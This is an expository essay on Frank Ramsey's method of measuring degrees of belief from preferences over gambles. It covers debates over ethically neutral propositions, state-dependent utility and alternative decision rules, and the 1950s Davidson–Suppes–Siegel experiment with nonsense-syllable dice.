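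The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1998 that hardly anything would be neutral even if atomic propositions existed. His example was the proposition that Dan Quayle, a former American vice president, has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel did not care about Quayle's hair, but he would care in possible worlds where he had bet money on it. The same is true of any other proposition, because people can bet on anything.

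Elliott replies that Ramsey's definition compares worlds that are alike in every other atomic respect, including how much money Sobel receives. Suppose Sobel bets on an even number. We compare a world in which the number is even and he collects $100 with one in which the number is odd and he still collects $100. He receives the same amount in both, so the bet gives him no reason to prefer either.

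This answers the objection as Sobel put it, but the objection could still apply to a gambler with scruples. In the world with the odd number, Sobel has money that he did not win. Someone who minds that will prefer the world with the even number, even though the two worlds differ in only one atomic proposition. A proposition is neutral in Ramsey's sense only if it does not affect anything the person cares about in any possible world, including compound facts such as whether the winnings were fair. It seems unlikely that any proposition meets this standard for anyone.

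### A definition without atoms

Bradley defines neutrality without atoms: *p* is ethically neutral for a person if, for every proposition *q* that is compatible with both *p* and its negation, the person is indifferent between *q*, "*p* and *q*" and "not *p* and *q*". This indifference is easy to believe if, for example, *p* is that a coin will land heads and *q* is that dogs exist.

The definition already excludes gambles, but Elliott credits the philosophers R. A. Briggs and Alan Hájek with a counterexample in which an ordinary proposition has the same effect as a gamble. Let *p* be the proposition that the coin will land heads. Let *q* be the proposition that either it lands heads and the person receives $100,000, or it lands tails and someone kicks the person in the shins. *q* is compatible with both heads and tails. But "*p* and *q*" amounts to heads and $100,000, while "not *p* and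 *q*" amounts to tails and a kick. Almost nobody is indifferent between those, so heads is not ethically neutral.

The same construction works for any proposition *p* that could be either true or false. Choose a good thing *g* and a bad thing *b*, both of which leave *p* open, and let *q* be "*p* and *g*, or not *p* and *b*". If *p* were neutral, the following would all be true:

1. *g* is exactly as good as "*p* and *g*", because *p* makes no difference to *g*.
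2. "*p* and *g*" is exactly as good as "not *p* and *b*". These are the same as "*p* and *q*" and "not *p* and *q*", and *p* makes no difference to *q*.
3. "Not *p* and *b*" is exactly as good as *b*, because *p* makes no difference to *b*.

So *g* is exactly as good as *b*, which contradicts the assumption that *g* is good and *b* is bad. A proposition can therefore be neutral in this sense only for a person who is indifferent between all the things that leave it open. The swap test requires the person to prefer one such thing to another, so on this definition nobody can have a neutral half-event. Propositions like "2 + 2 = 4" are trivially neutral because nothing is compatible with their being false, which also makes them useless for the swap test.

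Bradley accepts that perhaps no proposition is truly neutral, but says that some are clearly good approximations, and that an idealised theory like this needs nothing more. As Elliott points out, this doesn't solve the problem with the definition. $100,000 and a kick differ greatly in value, and we can construct countless propositions like *q* for any *p*, so no proposition is even close to neutral.

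### Limiting the definition to specific outcomes

The method only needs *p* to make no difference to the outcomes that appear in gambles. Unlike Bradley's definition, the one Elliott uses therefore requires *q* to be one of those outcomes. Ramsey's outcomes are highly specific. The proposition about the money and the kick leaves open which of the two the person will get, so it is not an outcome, and the counterexample no longer applies.

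Bradley's point about approximation is much stronger on this definition. Suppose a weekend away is better than an evening at home by 1 unit of utility if a covered coin shows heads, and by 1.02 units if it shows tails. A person who is indifferent in the swap test then has a degree of belief in heads of 1.02 / (1 + 1.02), or about 0.505. An experimenter who takes it to be one half is off by only about half a percentage point. The error was serious in the case of the farmer in the drought because the corresponding gaps were 1 and 3.

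Bradley also defends Ramsey's assumption by comparing it with Savage's. Savage's theory assumes that each outcome is equally desirable in every state of the world, but hot chocolate is more desirable on a cold evening than on a hot afternoon. Ramsey let the desirability of most things depend on what else is true. He needed only a few propositions, such as that a coin lands heads, that do not affect how desirable anything else is.

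The narrower definition still doesn't establish that neutral propositions exist. Elliott notes that Ramsey was vague about what the outcomes are, so we can't tell whether any of them leaves a given proposition open. The expected-utility rule doesn't imply that neutral propositions exist either.

The method needs more than the single neutral half-event in Ramsey's first axiom. For example, finding a midpoint can involve the gamble "theatre if heads, theatre if tails", which makes sense only if the description of the theatre allows for both heads and tails. Every outcome on the scale must therefore leave open at least one neutral half-event. Elliott suggests this as the axiom Ramsey should have used, unless he was willing to include gambles that could not turn out as described.

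How much this matters depends on what the method is for. An experimenter with a short list of prizes can check, for each one, whether a person who receives it cares how a coin lands. Donald Davidson, Suppes and Sidney Siegel used a specially made die in their experiment. But being measurable by Ramsey's method can't define what it is to have a degree of belief. By that definition, a person without a neutral half-event would have no degrees of belief, yet someone who cared how every coin fell could still be almost sure that the sun would rise tomorrow.

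In the 2024 book, Elliott answers a similar objection by Lina Eriksson and Hájek, who imagined a Zen monk indifferent between all outcomes. No choice could reveal what the monk believes, but the monk surely believes some things more strongly than others. Elliott replies that a degree of belief is a state that typically, but not always, has certain effects on preferences. The monk's beliefs would have these effects if the monk began to want things. The same reply applies to a person without a neutral half-event. It means giving up Ramsey's method as a strict definition of belief but keeping it as a way to measure belief in suitable people, which seems a reasonable compromise.

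### Neutral towards four outcomes at a time

Sobel proposed a weaker axiom, that for any four worlds there is a proposition that the person believes to degree one half and that is neutral towards each of them. Comparing the difference α − β with γ − δ involves only four outcomes, so the proposition in the gambles needs to be neutral only towards those four.

Suppose the person thinks there is a 50% chance that the heating at the theatre has broken down. A breakdown would affect how much they want to go to the theatre, but not how much they want dinner, a walk, a weekend away or an evening at the office. The experimenter could use the heating to compare differences in utility among those four, and a different proposition for comparisons that involve the theatre.

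With this change, one inconvenient outcome no longer disqualifies a proposition altogether. But the experimenter may have to find several suitable propositions and must assume that they would all give consistent results. For example, seven outcomes form 35 groups of four, although a single coin might work for all of them.

Elliott thinks it is hard to say what neutrality towards a particular world means. A complete world already settles whether the heating works, and Sobel's own definition again relies on atomic propositions to identify the world that differs only in this respect. This is much less of a problem for everyday prizes, because "dinner" leaves open whether the heating works, and the experimenter can ask whether it matters. Sobel's proposal therefore looks more useful as advice to experimenters than as a foundation for Ramsey's theory.

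### Exchanging outcomes of equal value

Elliott's 2017 article does away with the need for neutrality by changing the swap test. Ramsey exchanged the same two outcomes, so each had to be possible whether *p* was true or false. Elliott uses different outcomes that the person considers equally good. Suppose α is exactly as good as α′, and β exactly as good as β′, but the person prefers α to β. Suppose also that α and β′ include the truth of *p*, while β and α′ include its falsity. The person chooses between these gambles:

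- α if *p* is true, β if *p* is false
- β′ if *p* is true, α′ if *p* is false

Let *x* be the utility of α and α′, *y* the utility of β and β′, and *z* the person's degree of belief in *p*. If the person is indifferent between the gambles, then

*xz* + *y*(1 − *z*) = *yz* + *x*(1 − *z*)

Moving everything to the left-hand side and factorising gives

(*x* − *y*)(2*z* − 1) = 0

The person prefers α to β, so *x* − *y* is not zero, and *z* must be 1/2.

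The algebra is the same as Ramsey's, but the reason for using *x* on both sides is different. In Ramsey's test, *x* is the utility of "α and *p*" in one gamble and of "α and not *p*" in the other. These utilities are guaranteed to be equal only if *p* is neutral. In Elliott's test, each outcome includes the truth or falsity of *p*, so its utility reflects how the person feels about *p*. Both sides can use *x* because the person ranks α and α′ as equally good.

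The farmer's case shows how this works. When the experimenter exchanged a water pump and a radio, the farmer was indifferent, even though the farmer's degree of belief in rain was 0.75. Suppose the pump is worth 6 and the radio 5 if it rains, and that they are worth 3 and 0 if it stays dry. The experimenter first finds dry outcomes that the farmer considers exactly as good as the wet ones:

| If it rains | Equally good if it stays dry | Utility |
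|---|---|---|
| Pump | Pump and $300 | 6 |
| Radio | Pump and $200 | 5 |

The experimenter then offers a choice between "pump if it rains, pump and $200 if it stays dry" and "radio if it rains, pump and $300 if it stays dry". The first gamble is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.75, and the second is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.25. The farmer chooses the first, and the experimenter correctly concludes that the farmer thinks rain is more likely than not. The farmer still cares about rain as much as before, but this no longer distorts the test.

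Elliott compares differences in value in the same way. Any outcome in Ramsey's definition can be replaced with an equally good one, and the two gambles can depend on different propositions, as long as the person believes each to degree one half.

### The assumptions that replace neutrality

The new test works only if there are enough equally good outcomes. In place of Ramsey's first axiom, Elliott assumes that for any two worlds, the person believes to degree one half some proposition that is true in a world as good as the first and false in a world as good as the second. This implies that there are at least two worlds at each level of value, and that some proposition believed to degree one half is true in one and false in the other.

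Elliott defends this with a coin that somebody once tossed far away. It landed heads, but nobody had bet on it or paid attention, and it had no significant effect on history. For most people, a world in which this coin landed tails would be just as good. The same coin may matter a great deal in other worlds, for instance if someone's life depends on it. It would then not be neutral in Ramsey's sense, but that is not a problem here. If there are no coins, or if coins matter too much, some other event with an even chance will usually do.

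Elliott admits that for a few worlds there might be no other world of equal value, or none that differs in a suitable way. It would then be impossible to compare some differences in value, but the rest of the scale would remain.

The new assumption is weaker than Ramsey's, but the example depends on the same kind of indifference to a coin that made Ramsey's assumption plausible. In a footnote, Elliott calls a proposition "ethically substitutable" at a given level of value if it is true in one world at that level and false in another. The new axiom implies that such propositions exist. A person therefore still has to be indifferent to how some events turn out, but only in some worlds at each level of value, and the events can differ from level to level.

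Elliott's theorem also falls short of Ramsey's aim of deriving the laws of probability. The degrees of belief it produces lie between 0 and 1 but need not obey those laws. A person could satisfy all the axioms and still believe "it will rain and be windy" more strongly than "it will rain". If the order in which the experimenter describes a gamble's outcomes makes no difference to the person, the degrees of belief in *p* and not *p* will add up to 1. A further condition rules out the mistake about rain and wind. But to get the full addition law, Elliott would have to assume it more or less directly or introduce more complicated gambles. Elliott regards this flexibility as an advantage because real people's beliefs are often incoherent, and that seems right if the aim is only to measure beliefs.

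Little has been published about the theorem. The Australian National University's record of Elliott's article lists five citations, and the fullest later treatment is Elliott's own book. The book's finite version of the theorem again allows only gambles whose outcomes include the conditions under which they occur, so it doesn't need neutral propositions either.

Elliott also explains there what happens when suitable outcomes are missing. Suppose no sure outcome is exactly as good as "weekend if the train is on time, home if not", but dinner is better than this gamble and the theatre is worse. If the weekend has a utility of 1, dinner 0.75, the theatre 0.5 and home 0, the person's degree of belief that the train will be on time must be between 0.5 and 0.75. This makes it easier to accept axioms that assume unrealistically many outcomes, since when they fail, the measurement is usually less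 precise but still useful.

All these versions still rely on other idealisations. Nobody could compare infinitely many gambles, and a person's beliefs and desires might change during a long series of questions. Complete worlds are too detailed for anyone to imagine. Elliott shows that the 2017 theorem works equally well if outcomes are less specific propositions, provided that each still settles whether its gamble's condition is true.

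### Weather that follows a coin

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed a rival theory of decision, objected that Ramsey's almighty experimenter would disturb the beliefs being measured. The objection applies whether or not the method uses neutral propositions. To compare sunshine with snow by Ramsey's method, an experimenter might offer "sunshine tomorrow if this coin lands heads, snow if it lands tails". The person can treat this as a real option only if they believe the experimenter can make the weather depend on a coin toss.

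That belief changes the person's other beliefs. If their degree of belief in sunshine was 0.7, it must become 0.5 once they accept the gamble as genuine and think heads as likely as tails. The change may also affect the belief that the experimenter wants to measure. In one of Bradley's examples, the weather depends on whether Labour wins the next election. Someone convinced that a stranger controls the weather might reasonably wonder whether the stranger controls elections too, and this could change how likely they think a Labour win is.

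Bradley replies that the person doesn't have to believe any of this. The experimenter can ask which the person would prefer to be true: sunshine if Labour wins and rain if it doesn't, or the reverse. This is different from asking how strongly the person believes that Labour will win. The experimenter still works that out from the person's preferences, but learns the preferences from answers instead of choices.

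Ramsey could probably have accepted this, since he distrusted only direct reports of degrees of belief. He also pointed out that physicists routinely measure hypothetical quantities. The electric intensity at a point, for example, is the force that would act on a unit charge placed there.

Bradley acknowledges a drawback to this reply. He says a method based on observing choices is "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers", whereas asking people about their preferences requires language and some ability to reflect on what one wants. The person must also, as Elliott notes, keep their other beliefs fixed while imagining the gamble, which some people may find difficult.

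The question also has to be clear. "Sunshine if heads, snow if tails" could describe a coincidence, in which the coin happens to land heads before a sunny day or tails before a snowy one. Suppose a person thinks heads as likely as tails, believes in sunshine to degree 0.7, and expects snow otherwise. Their degree of belief is 0.35 in heads with sunshine and 0.15 in tails with snow. If they consider how pleased they would be to learn that one of these combinations will occur, sunshine gets a weight of 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7. With sunshine worth 1 and snow worth 0, the belief formula would then give a degree of belief in heads of 0.7 instead of the correct 0.5. To get the correct answer, the person has to imagine that the coin determines the weather, without changing their confidence in heads.

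The experimenter can avoid these complications by using ordinary prizes. Someone offered a theatre ticket if a coin lands heads doesn't have to imagine or believe anything strange, because the experimenter can hand over the ticket.

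## Does the method fix beliefs and utilities uniquely?

Two experimenters can apply Ramsey's method to the same person and record different utilities, because each chooses a zero and a unit. These choices don't affect the measured degrees of belief. Elliott points out that, under Ramsey's axioms and further assumptions, the utilities can differ in no other way and only one set of degrees of belief fits the person's preferences. In Jeffrey's rival theory, several sets of degrees of belief can fit the same preferences.

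But this uniqueness depends on assuming that the half-event is neutral and that the person follows the expected-utility rule. If either assumption fails, quite different beliefs can fit the same choices.

### Two descriptions of the same bets

Suppose a person thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow. For this person, a hot meal has a utility of 8 and a book 4, whatever the weather, and getting nothing has a utility of 0. A second person believes in rain to degree 0.8, and prizes matter less to them in the rain. Their utilities are the first person's multiplied by 0.625 for rain and by 2.5 for dry weather. The meal therefore has a utility of 5 in the rain and 20 in dry weather, and the book 2.5 and 10.

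| Gamble | Belief in rain 0.5 | Belief in rain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Meal if it rains, book if dry | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 |
| Book if it rains, meal if dry | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 |
| Meal if it rains, nothing if dry | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Book in any weather | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 |

The two people value every gamble on the weather equally, so they will always make the same choices. The expected-utility rule uses only the product of a degree of belief and a utility, and 0.5 × 8 equals 0.8 × 5. We can change the degrees of belief for any event without changing the choices if we multiply the utilities in each state by the old degree of belief divided by the new one. Here the multipliers are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

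The second person has *state-dependent utility*, which means that the utility of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a more realistic example, adapted from one that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage. A serious illness has paralysed a man, and his wife does not know whether he will recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her degree of belief that he will recover is 0.9, because a nine-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 balances a one-in-ten chance of gaining $90,000. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they can spend it together. If each dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a degree of belief of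 0.75.

### Savage's assumption

Savage avoided this problem by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Only one of the descriptions that fit a person's choices meets this assumption, and Savage treated the probabilities in that description as the person's degrees of belief. In the weather example, this gives a probability of 0.5.

Choices can sometimes show that the assumption of constant utilities is false. Someone who prefers hot chocolate to lemonade on cold days but lemonade on hot days does not value drinks independently of the weather. Similarly, a woman might be willing to gamble with money if her husband is well but not if he is ill, and no utilities for money that stay the same in both cases would fit her choices.

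But choices can't show that the assumption is true. The person who believes in rain to degree 0.8 ranks the meal above the book and compares risks in the same way in all weathers. This person satisfies all of Savage's postulates, yet applying his theory gives the wrong degree of belief. Tsakas thinks economists often overlook this because they confuse having the same preferences in every state with having the same utilities. According to *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026), the economist Edi Karni likewise argued in 2017 that state-dependent utility is compatible with Savage's postulates.

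Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities inferred from a person's preferences can depend on the choice of prize. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) outlines their example, in which assuming constant utility for dollars gives one set of probabilities and assuming it for yen gives another. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100 yen if the government wins an election and 150 yen if the opposition wins. A person whose utility is proportional to dollars, whoever wins, thinks the two results equally likely. They are indifferent between 10,000 yen if the government wins and 15,000 yen if the opposition does, because each prize is worth $100. An experimenter who assumes that yen have constant utility will infer a degree of belief of 0.6 in a government victory, while one who assumes this of dollars will infer 0.5. Both have followed Savage's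 theory correctly, and they could not work out which currency to use from further bets on the election.

In his footnote on the belief formula, Ramsey described the outcomes more fully, as "$100 on a wet day" and "$100 on a dry day". This would not work for Savage, who needed options that give the same outcome in every state, because nothing can give someone $100 on a wet day if the day is dry.

Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". His position was reasonable for someone who wanted to predict choices, because all the descriptions predict the same ones. It is much less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the wife believes about her husband's illness. The problem also persists in more general theories. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) extends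 Savage's model to people who care about what would have happened if they had decided differently. In one version of the model, preferences again fix only the product of probability and utility.

### How far Ramsey escapes

Ramsey could let the value of a prize depend on the weather, because he had a coin with which to compare prizes in different weathers. Suppose an extra $100 adds 1 unit of utility on a wet day and 4 units on a dry day, and smaller sums add proportionately less. The experimenter asks the person to compare these gambles:

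- a dry day with an extra $25 if the coin shows heads, a wet day with no extra money if it shows tails
- a dry day with no extra money if the coin shows heads, a wet day with an extra $100 if it shows tails

If the coin is a neutral half-event, the person will be indifferent, since $25 on a dry day is worth as much to them as $100 on a wet one. The experimenter now knows that money is worth four times as much to them in dry weather. If the person is also indifferent between winning $100 if it rains and winning $100 if it doesn't, their degree of belief in rain must be 0.8, because 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4.

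However, the experimenter uses more evidence than Savage allowed himself. No bookmaker can make the weather depend on a coin toss, so the person has to imagine that it does. Some later theories use similar comparisons. For example, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes specify both what the person gets and the state in which they get it. Together, the two sets of preferences yield a subjective probability and utilities that can vary with the state.

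The coin must still be neutral, and the swap test alone can't establish that. Suppose *p* is the proposition that a football fan's team wins tonight, and that a win adds a fixed amount *c* to the utility of whatever prize the fan receives. The fan is indifferent in the swap test if

B(*p*)(α + *c*) + [1 − B(*p*)]β = B(*p*)(β + *c*) + [1 − B(*p*)]α

The term B(*p*)*c* appears on both sides and cancels, so the fan's degree of belief in a win must be 1/2, as before. The swap test still gives the right answer even though the fan cares about the match.

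Now suppose instead that the fan believes in a win to degree 0.8, and that treats matter four times as much after a defeat, when the fan needs cheering up. The expected utility of "α if they win, β if they lose" is

0.8 × α + 0.2 × 4β = 0.8α + 0.8β

Exchanging α and β doesn't change this sum, so the fan is indifferent and the experimenter wrongly records a degree of belief of 1/2. Repeating the swap test with other prizes won't reveal the mistake, because the fan will pass with any prizes. The farmer in the drought, by contrast, passed with a pump and a radio but might have failed with other prizes.

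The error also affects related beliefs. Suppose the fan thinks the team's new striker has an even chance of scoring if the team wins and no chance if it loses. The fan's degree of belief that the striker will score is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. But in bets with ordinary prizes, a win has a weight of 0.8 × 1 and a defeat has a weight of 0.2 × 4, for a total of 1.6. The striker's goal has a weight of 0.4, so an experimenter who ignores the effect of the result on the prizes will measure the belief as 0.4 / 1.6, or 0.25.

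### Evidence that an event is neutral

The best evidence comes from comparisons without uncertainty, such as whether a person would rather have dinner with the covered coin showing heads or with it showing tails. Beliefs can't influence the answers, because each option specifies how the event turns out. If the person is indifferent each time, the difference in utility between any two prizes must be the same whether *p* is true or false, so the swap test is reliable. The fan would not be indifferent even in the first comparison.

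This check is stricter than necessary, since it also excludes a person who enjoys winning by the same amount whatever the prize. But it suits coins and dice, because the experimenter can turn the question into a real choice. Before handing over a theatre ticket, the experimenter can let the person choose which way up the coin should lie, and see whether they would pay even a small sum to have it one way. A superstitious person might not care how a coin lies but still care how it lands, so the experimenter also needs some ordinary knowledge of people.

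That knowledge matters even more if the experimenter tries many events and keeps whichever one passes the swap test. Any particular event is very unlikely to affect the prizes by exactly the amount that hides an unequal belief, but a large enough collection of events is likely to include one that does. It is safer to start with an event that nobody has a reason to care about and then run the swap test.

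Bradley considers Ramsey's assumption that there are a few neutral propositions much weaker than Savage's assumption. For example, the temperature on the moon makes no difference to how much Bradley enjoys a swim. He adds that attempts to repair Savage's theory always make it more complex and require stronger assumptions. The comparison seems fair, since the neutrality of one well-chosen coin is easier to defend than that of rain, illness and elections. But Ramsey's assumption is still about utility, and ordinary bets confirm it no more than they confirm Savage's.

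Tsakas's solution uses ordinary bets and a different kind of neutral event. Suppose the paralysed man has a 50 percent chance of receiving a new drug in a trial and otherwise gets a placebo. The drug is not ethically neutral for his wife, because she hopes it will cure him. Once his health is settled, however, she doesn't care whether he took the drug or the placebo. She can therefore bet on whether he took the drug, with the bet cancelled unless he recovers. A given sum of money will then be worth the same to her whichever he took, since he will be well in either case.

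Suppose these bets show that she believes he took the drug to degree 2/3 given that he recovers, and similar bets give 1/4 given that he stays paralysed. If *x* is her degree of belief in his recovery and she accepts the stated 50 percent, then

(2/3)*x* + (1/4)(1 − *x*) = 1/2

so *x* is 0.6. Her degree of belief in his recovery given that he took the placebo is (1/3 × 0.6) / 0.5, or 0.4. This is what she would have believed if there had been no trial, and the experimenter has found it without assuming anything about how much more she values money if he is well.

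The method requires her to think that the drug affects his chances, and it fails if the drug has side effects that she would mind even after he recovered. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers also replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. Other methods have their own drawbacks. Karni proposed very large stakes, which are expensive unless they are hypothetical. The economist Jacques Drèze relied on people's ability to influence the event, so his approach cannot measure beliefs about the past. Jay Lu's approach, which tracks how choices change as people receive information, may need a lot of data.

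### Other rules for combining belief and utility

Even with a neutral coin, Ramsey's method can give the wrong degrees of belief if a person combines beliefs and utilities in some way other than expected utility. Suppose someone weights each outcome by the square root of their degree of belief in it. They believe to degree 0.25 that a coin shows heads and to degree 0.25 that it shows tails, so each side gets a weight of 0.5. They believe to degree 0.5625 that a train will be on time and to degree 0.0625 that it will be late, so those outcomes get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Ramsey's method would give degrees of belief of 0.5 in heads and 0.75 in a punctual train, even though this person's beliefs don't obey the laws of probability.

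The philosopher Lyle Zynda drew attention to such alternatives in 2000. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give a stranger example, which replaces each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2. A probability of one half becomes 0, three quarters becomes 2, and zero becomes −1. The new numbers break every law of probability, but they put propositions in the same order as the old ones. A suitable choice rule can convert them back into the original probabilities and so predict the same preferences. A theorem that a person's degrees of belief are unique therefore establishes uniqueness only among probabilities, and only under the expected-utility rule.

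If the person applies the same rule to heads and tails, indifference in the swap test still shows that they believe in each equally. But to conclude that each degree of belief is one half, the experimenter has to assume that the degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

Zynda responded that the different numbers describe the same state of mind, and that only what they have in common is real. On this view, a person can think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. Someone offered a prize for betting correctly would choose "2 + 2 = 4" over "George W. Bush is an alien" without having to think. They would take longer to decide whether Bush or Dick Cheney is more likely to be an alien, and the obvious explanation is that these two beliefs are closer in strength.

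A comparison with length suggests a less drastic version of Zynda's view. Surveyors could record the square of every length, listing rods of 3 and 4 metres as 9 and 16. They would need an awkward rule for rods laid end to end, because the combined length would be listed as 49 rather than 25, the sum of the two entries. The rods would be the same, and one rod could still be much longer than another. If the square-root rule merely redescribes a person's beliefs in this way, it makes no important difference. This defence does not apply to the wife's beliefs about her husband, because 0.9 and 0.75 are competing answers under a single rule.

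Meacham and Weisberg also object more generally that being able to describe someone in a certain way does not make the description true. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires while his preferences stay the same. A representation theorem would still assign Holmes his old beliefs. To rule this out, we have to add the assumption that people's preferences come from their beliefs and desires by the expected-utility rule. As a claim about psychology, this conflicts with many experiments. It could instead be a definition of belief and desire, but then anyone who had beliefs and desires would automatically maximise expected utility, and it would be pointless to advise them to.

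One reply is Ramsey's view that guiding action is part of what makes something a belief. Elliott suggests reading his theorem as spelling out exactly what degrees of belief do. If a state never made Holmes act as though Irene Adler was in danger, it's doubtful that it would count as a belief that she was. This makes the Holmes story less persuasive, but it doesn't show that the connection between belief and action takes exactly the form of expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg point out that anger, fear and habit also affect what people do.

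Bradley replies more modestly that expected utility is simply an assumption behind the measurement. Elliott adds that the theory only has to be roughly right for simple gambles with two outcomes, considered when calm and sober, so a person could choose badly among more complicated options and still be measurable. This defence is more convincing, partly because the assumption can be tested. If different prizes give different degrees of belief about the same train, something in the theory is wrong. But passing the test would not rule out the square-root rule, which predicts the same choices.

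Some philosophers defend the laws of probability without appealing to choice, by arguing that beliefs which obey them are closer to the truth. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, considers a theory of rational preference that starts with those probabilities. Such a theory would not need to construct probabilities from preferences and then show that they are the person's real beliefs, but an experimenter would still need some way to find out what those beliefs are.

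## How did Davidson, Suppes and Siegel turn the method into an experiment?

Ramsey's method remained a thought experiment for 28 years. In 1954 the Stanford philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried it on students who gambled for small change. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) describes their work as the first attempt to measure subjective probability from people's choices after measuring their utilities.

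The three conceived the experiments in November 1953 and finished them by the middle of 1954. They issued a technical report in August 1955. Davidson and Suppes then published a book, *Decision Making* (1957), with Siegel as collaborator. Suppes had never run an experiment before. In *A Philosopher as Psychologist* he recalls their "many quandaries" and the advice they sought from Stanford's psychologists.

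### The Harvard experiment

Davidson, Suppes and Siegel wanted to improve on an experiment that Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, had run at Harvard in the spring of 1949 and described in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). According to Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard took part, gambling with their pay of a dollar an hour. Fourteen of them finished.

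The experimenters showed each player a card with a hand of poker dice, such as 66431, and a sum of money. A player who refused the bet neither won nor lost. A player who accepted rolled five dice, won the sum if the roll beat the hand, and otherwise lost 5¢. The players knew the odds. Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of no change at 0 and the utility of losing 5¢ at −1, then varied the prize until the player accepted the bet half the time, which they took as a sign of indifference. If the chance of winning was one third and the player was indifferent when the prize was 12¢, then

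0 = ⅓ × U(12¢) + ⅔ × (−1)

so 12¢ had a utility of 2. Seven hands of different difficulty gave seven points on each player's utility curve. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices about bets on two hands at once, and judged the predictions disappointing but right in their general direction. The Harvard Crimson's *'Roll' em!' Cry Soc. Rel. Guinea Pigs* reported a difference between the groups: the students insisted on fair odds, while the guardsmen would accept worse ones if the prize was interesting enough.

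One of Davidson and colleagues' three criticisms of this design was that it did not check whether the numbers formed an interval scale. Each utility came from its own equation, so the arithmetic would produce a curve whatever prizes a player settled on. But if four outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the player should be indifferent between an even chance of the outcomes worth 0 and 3 and an even chance of those worth 1 and 2, and the experimenter has to test whether this holds. The bets on two hands did test the curves to some extent, but Mosteller and Nogee had not specified their predictions precisely enough for a reader to tell what success would have shown.

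The second criticism was that nearly every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so a player's like or dislike of betting itself would distort the measured utilities. In a choice between two gambles, this feeling applies to both and cancels out.

Finally, because of the problem of two unknowns, Mosteller and Nogee had to assume that the players' degrees of belief matched the true odds. The player who was indifferent at 12¢ may have believed that the chance of winning was one third, so that 12¢ had a utility of 2. But if utility was proportional to money, 12¢ had a utility of 2.4, and the player's degree of belief was about 0.29. Mosteller and Nogee had noticed that their data could support either reading.

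### Students who gambled with their wages

The Stanford team found 19 male students through the university's employment service. The students had applied for dull work, such as stapling or cleaning yards, at $1 an hour. When each arrived, the experimenter told him that a subject had cancelled and offered him a place in an experiment instead. He would have to gamble with his $2 wages for the two-hour session, and if he lost everything early, he would have to staple for the remaining time without further pay. One person refused. The team had privately promised the employment service that nobody would average less than $2 a session, and could keep the promise by adding offers that paid the student whatever the outcome.

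The student received $2 in poker chips and sat opposite the experimenter at a round green gambling table. The experimenter read out two gambles, and the student had to choose one, taking as long as he liked. Moscati notes that the team insisted on real payments because they thought decision theory was about actual behaviour.

### Finding an even chance

The method needed a neutral half-event, and the obvious candidates failed. In pilot studies, the team tried heads against tails, odd against even numbers on a die, and two coins that matched against two that did not, but each time most students favoured one side. As with the football fan, a mere fondness for heads would not have affected the swap test. The students must therefore have thought one side more likely or wanted their wins to come on that side, and either would rule out the event.

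The team then had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Earlier research had found that people associate almost nothing with syllables like these. Siegel's widow later credited him with the idea, though Moscati found no evidence to confirm or refute her account.

Because the experiment used whole cents, the students had to pass the swap test only to within one cent. Two offers from a typical opening sequence show how it worked:

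- "5¢ if ZOJ, −5¢ if ZEJ" or "−5¢ if ZOJ, 6¢ if ZEJ"
- "13¢ if ZOJ, −2¢ if ZEJ" or "−3¢ if ZOJ, 13¢ if ZEJ"

A student who thinks the syllables equally likely should choose the second gamble in the first pair and the first gamble in the second, since each is a cent better than its mirror image. A student who thinks ZOJ sufficiently more likely will choose the other gamble in the first pair, and one who thinks ZEJ sufficiently more likely will choose the other gamble in the second. If a student's utility is proportional to money, making both expected choices means that his degree of belief in ZOJ is between about 0.48 and 0.52.

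The die passed with every student, as did two others, one with WUH and XEQ and one with QUG and QUJ. The team had tried several other events first, but the die was unlikely to have passed by accident. They had chosen the syllables for their lack of meaning, which gave an independent reason to think nobody cared about them, and they repeated the test with each new student. The experimenter also told students that the dice were fair to within a ten-thousandth of an inch, but the test did not depend on their believing it.

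### Keeping luck out of the choices

The pilots had also shown that students changed their choices as they played. Runs of wins or losses and changes in the size of the stakes made them hopeful or gloomy. After the first few bets, the experimenter therefore asked the student to make two or three choices before rolling for any of them. By the time the experimenter began measuring utility, the student was making all his choices first and settling up at the end. His choices were binding, so each one still involved real money. The experimenter said that only 25 or 30 choices remained, when there were usually more than twice as many, but nobody seemed to notice.

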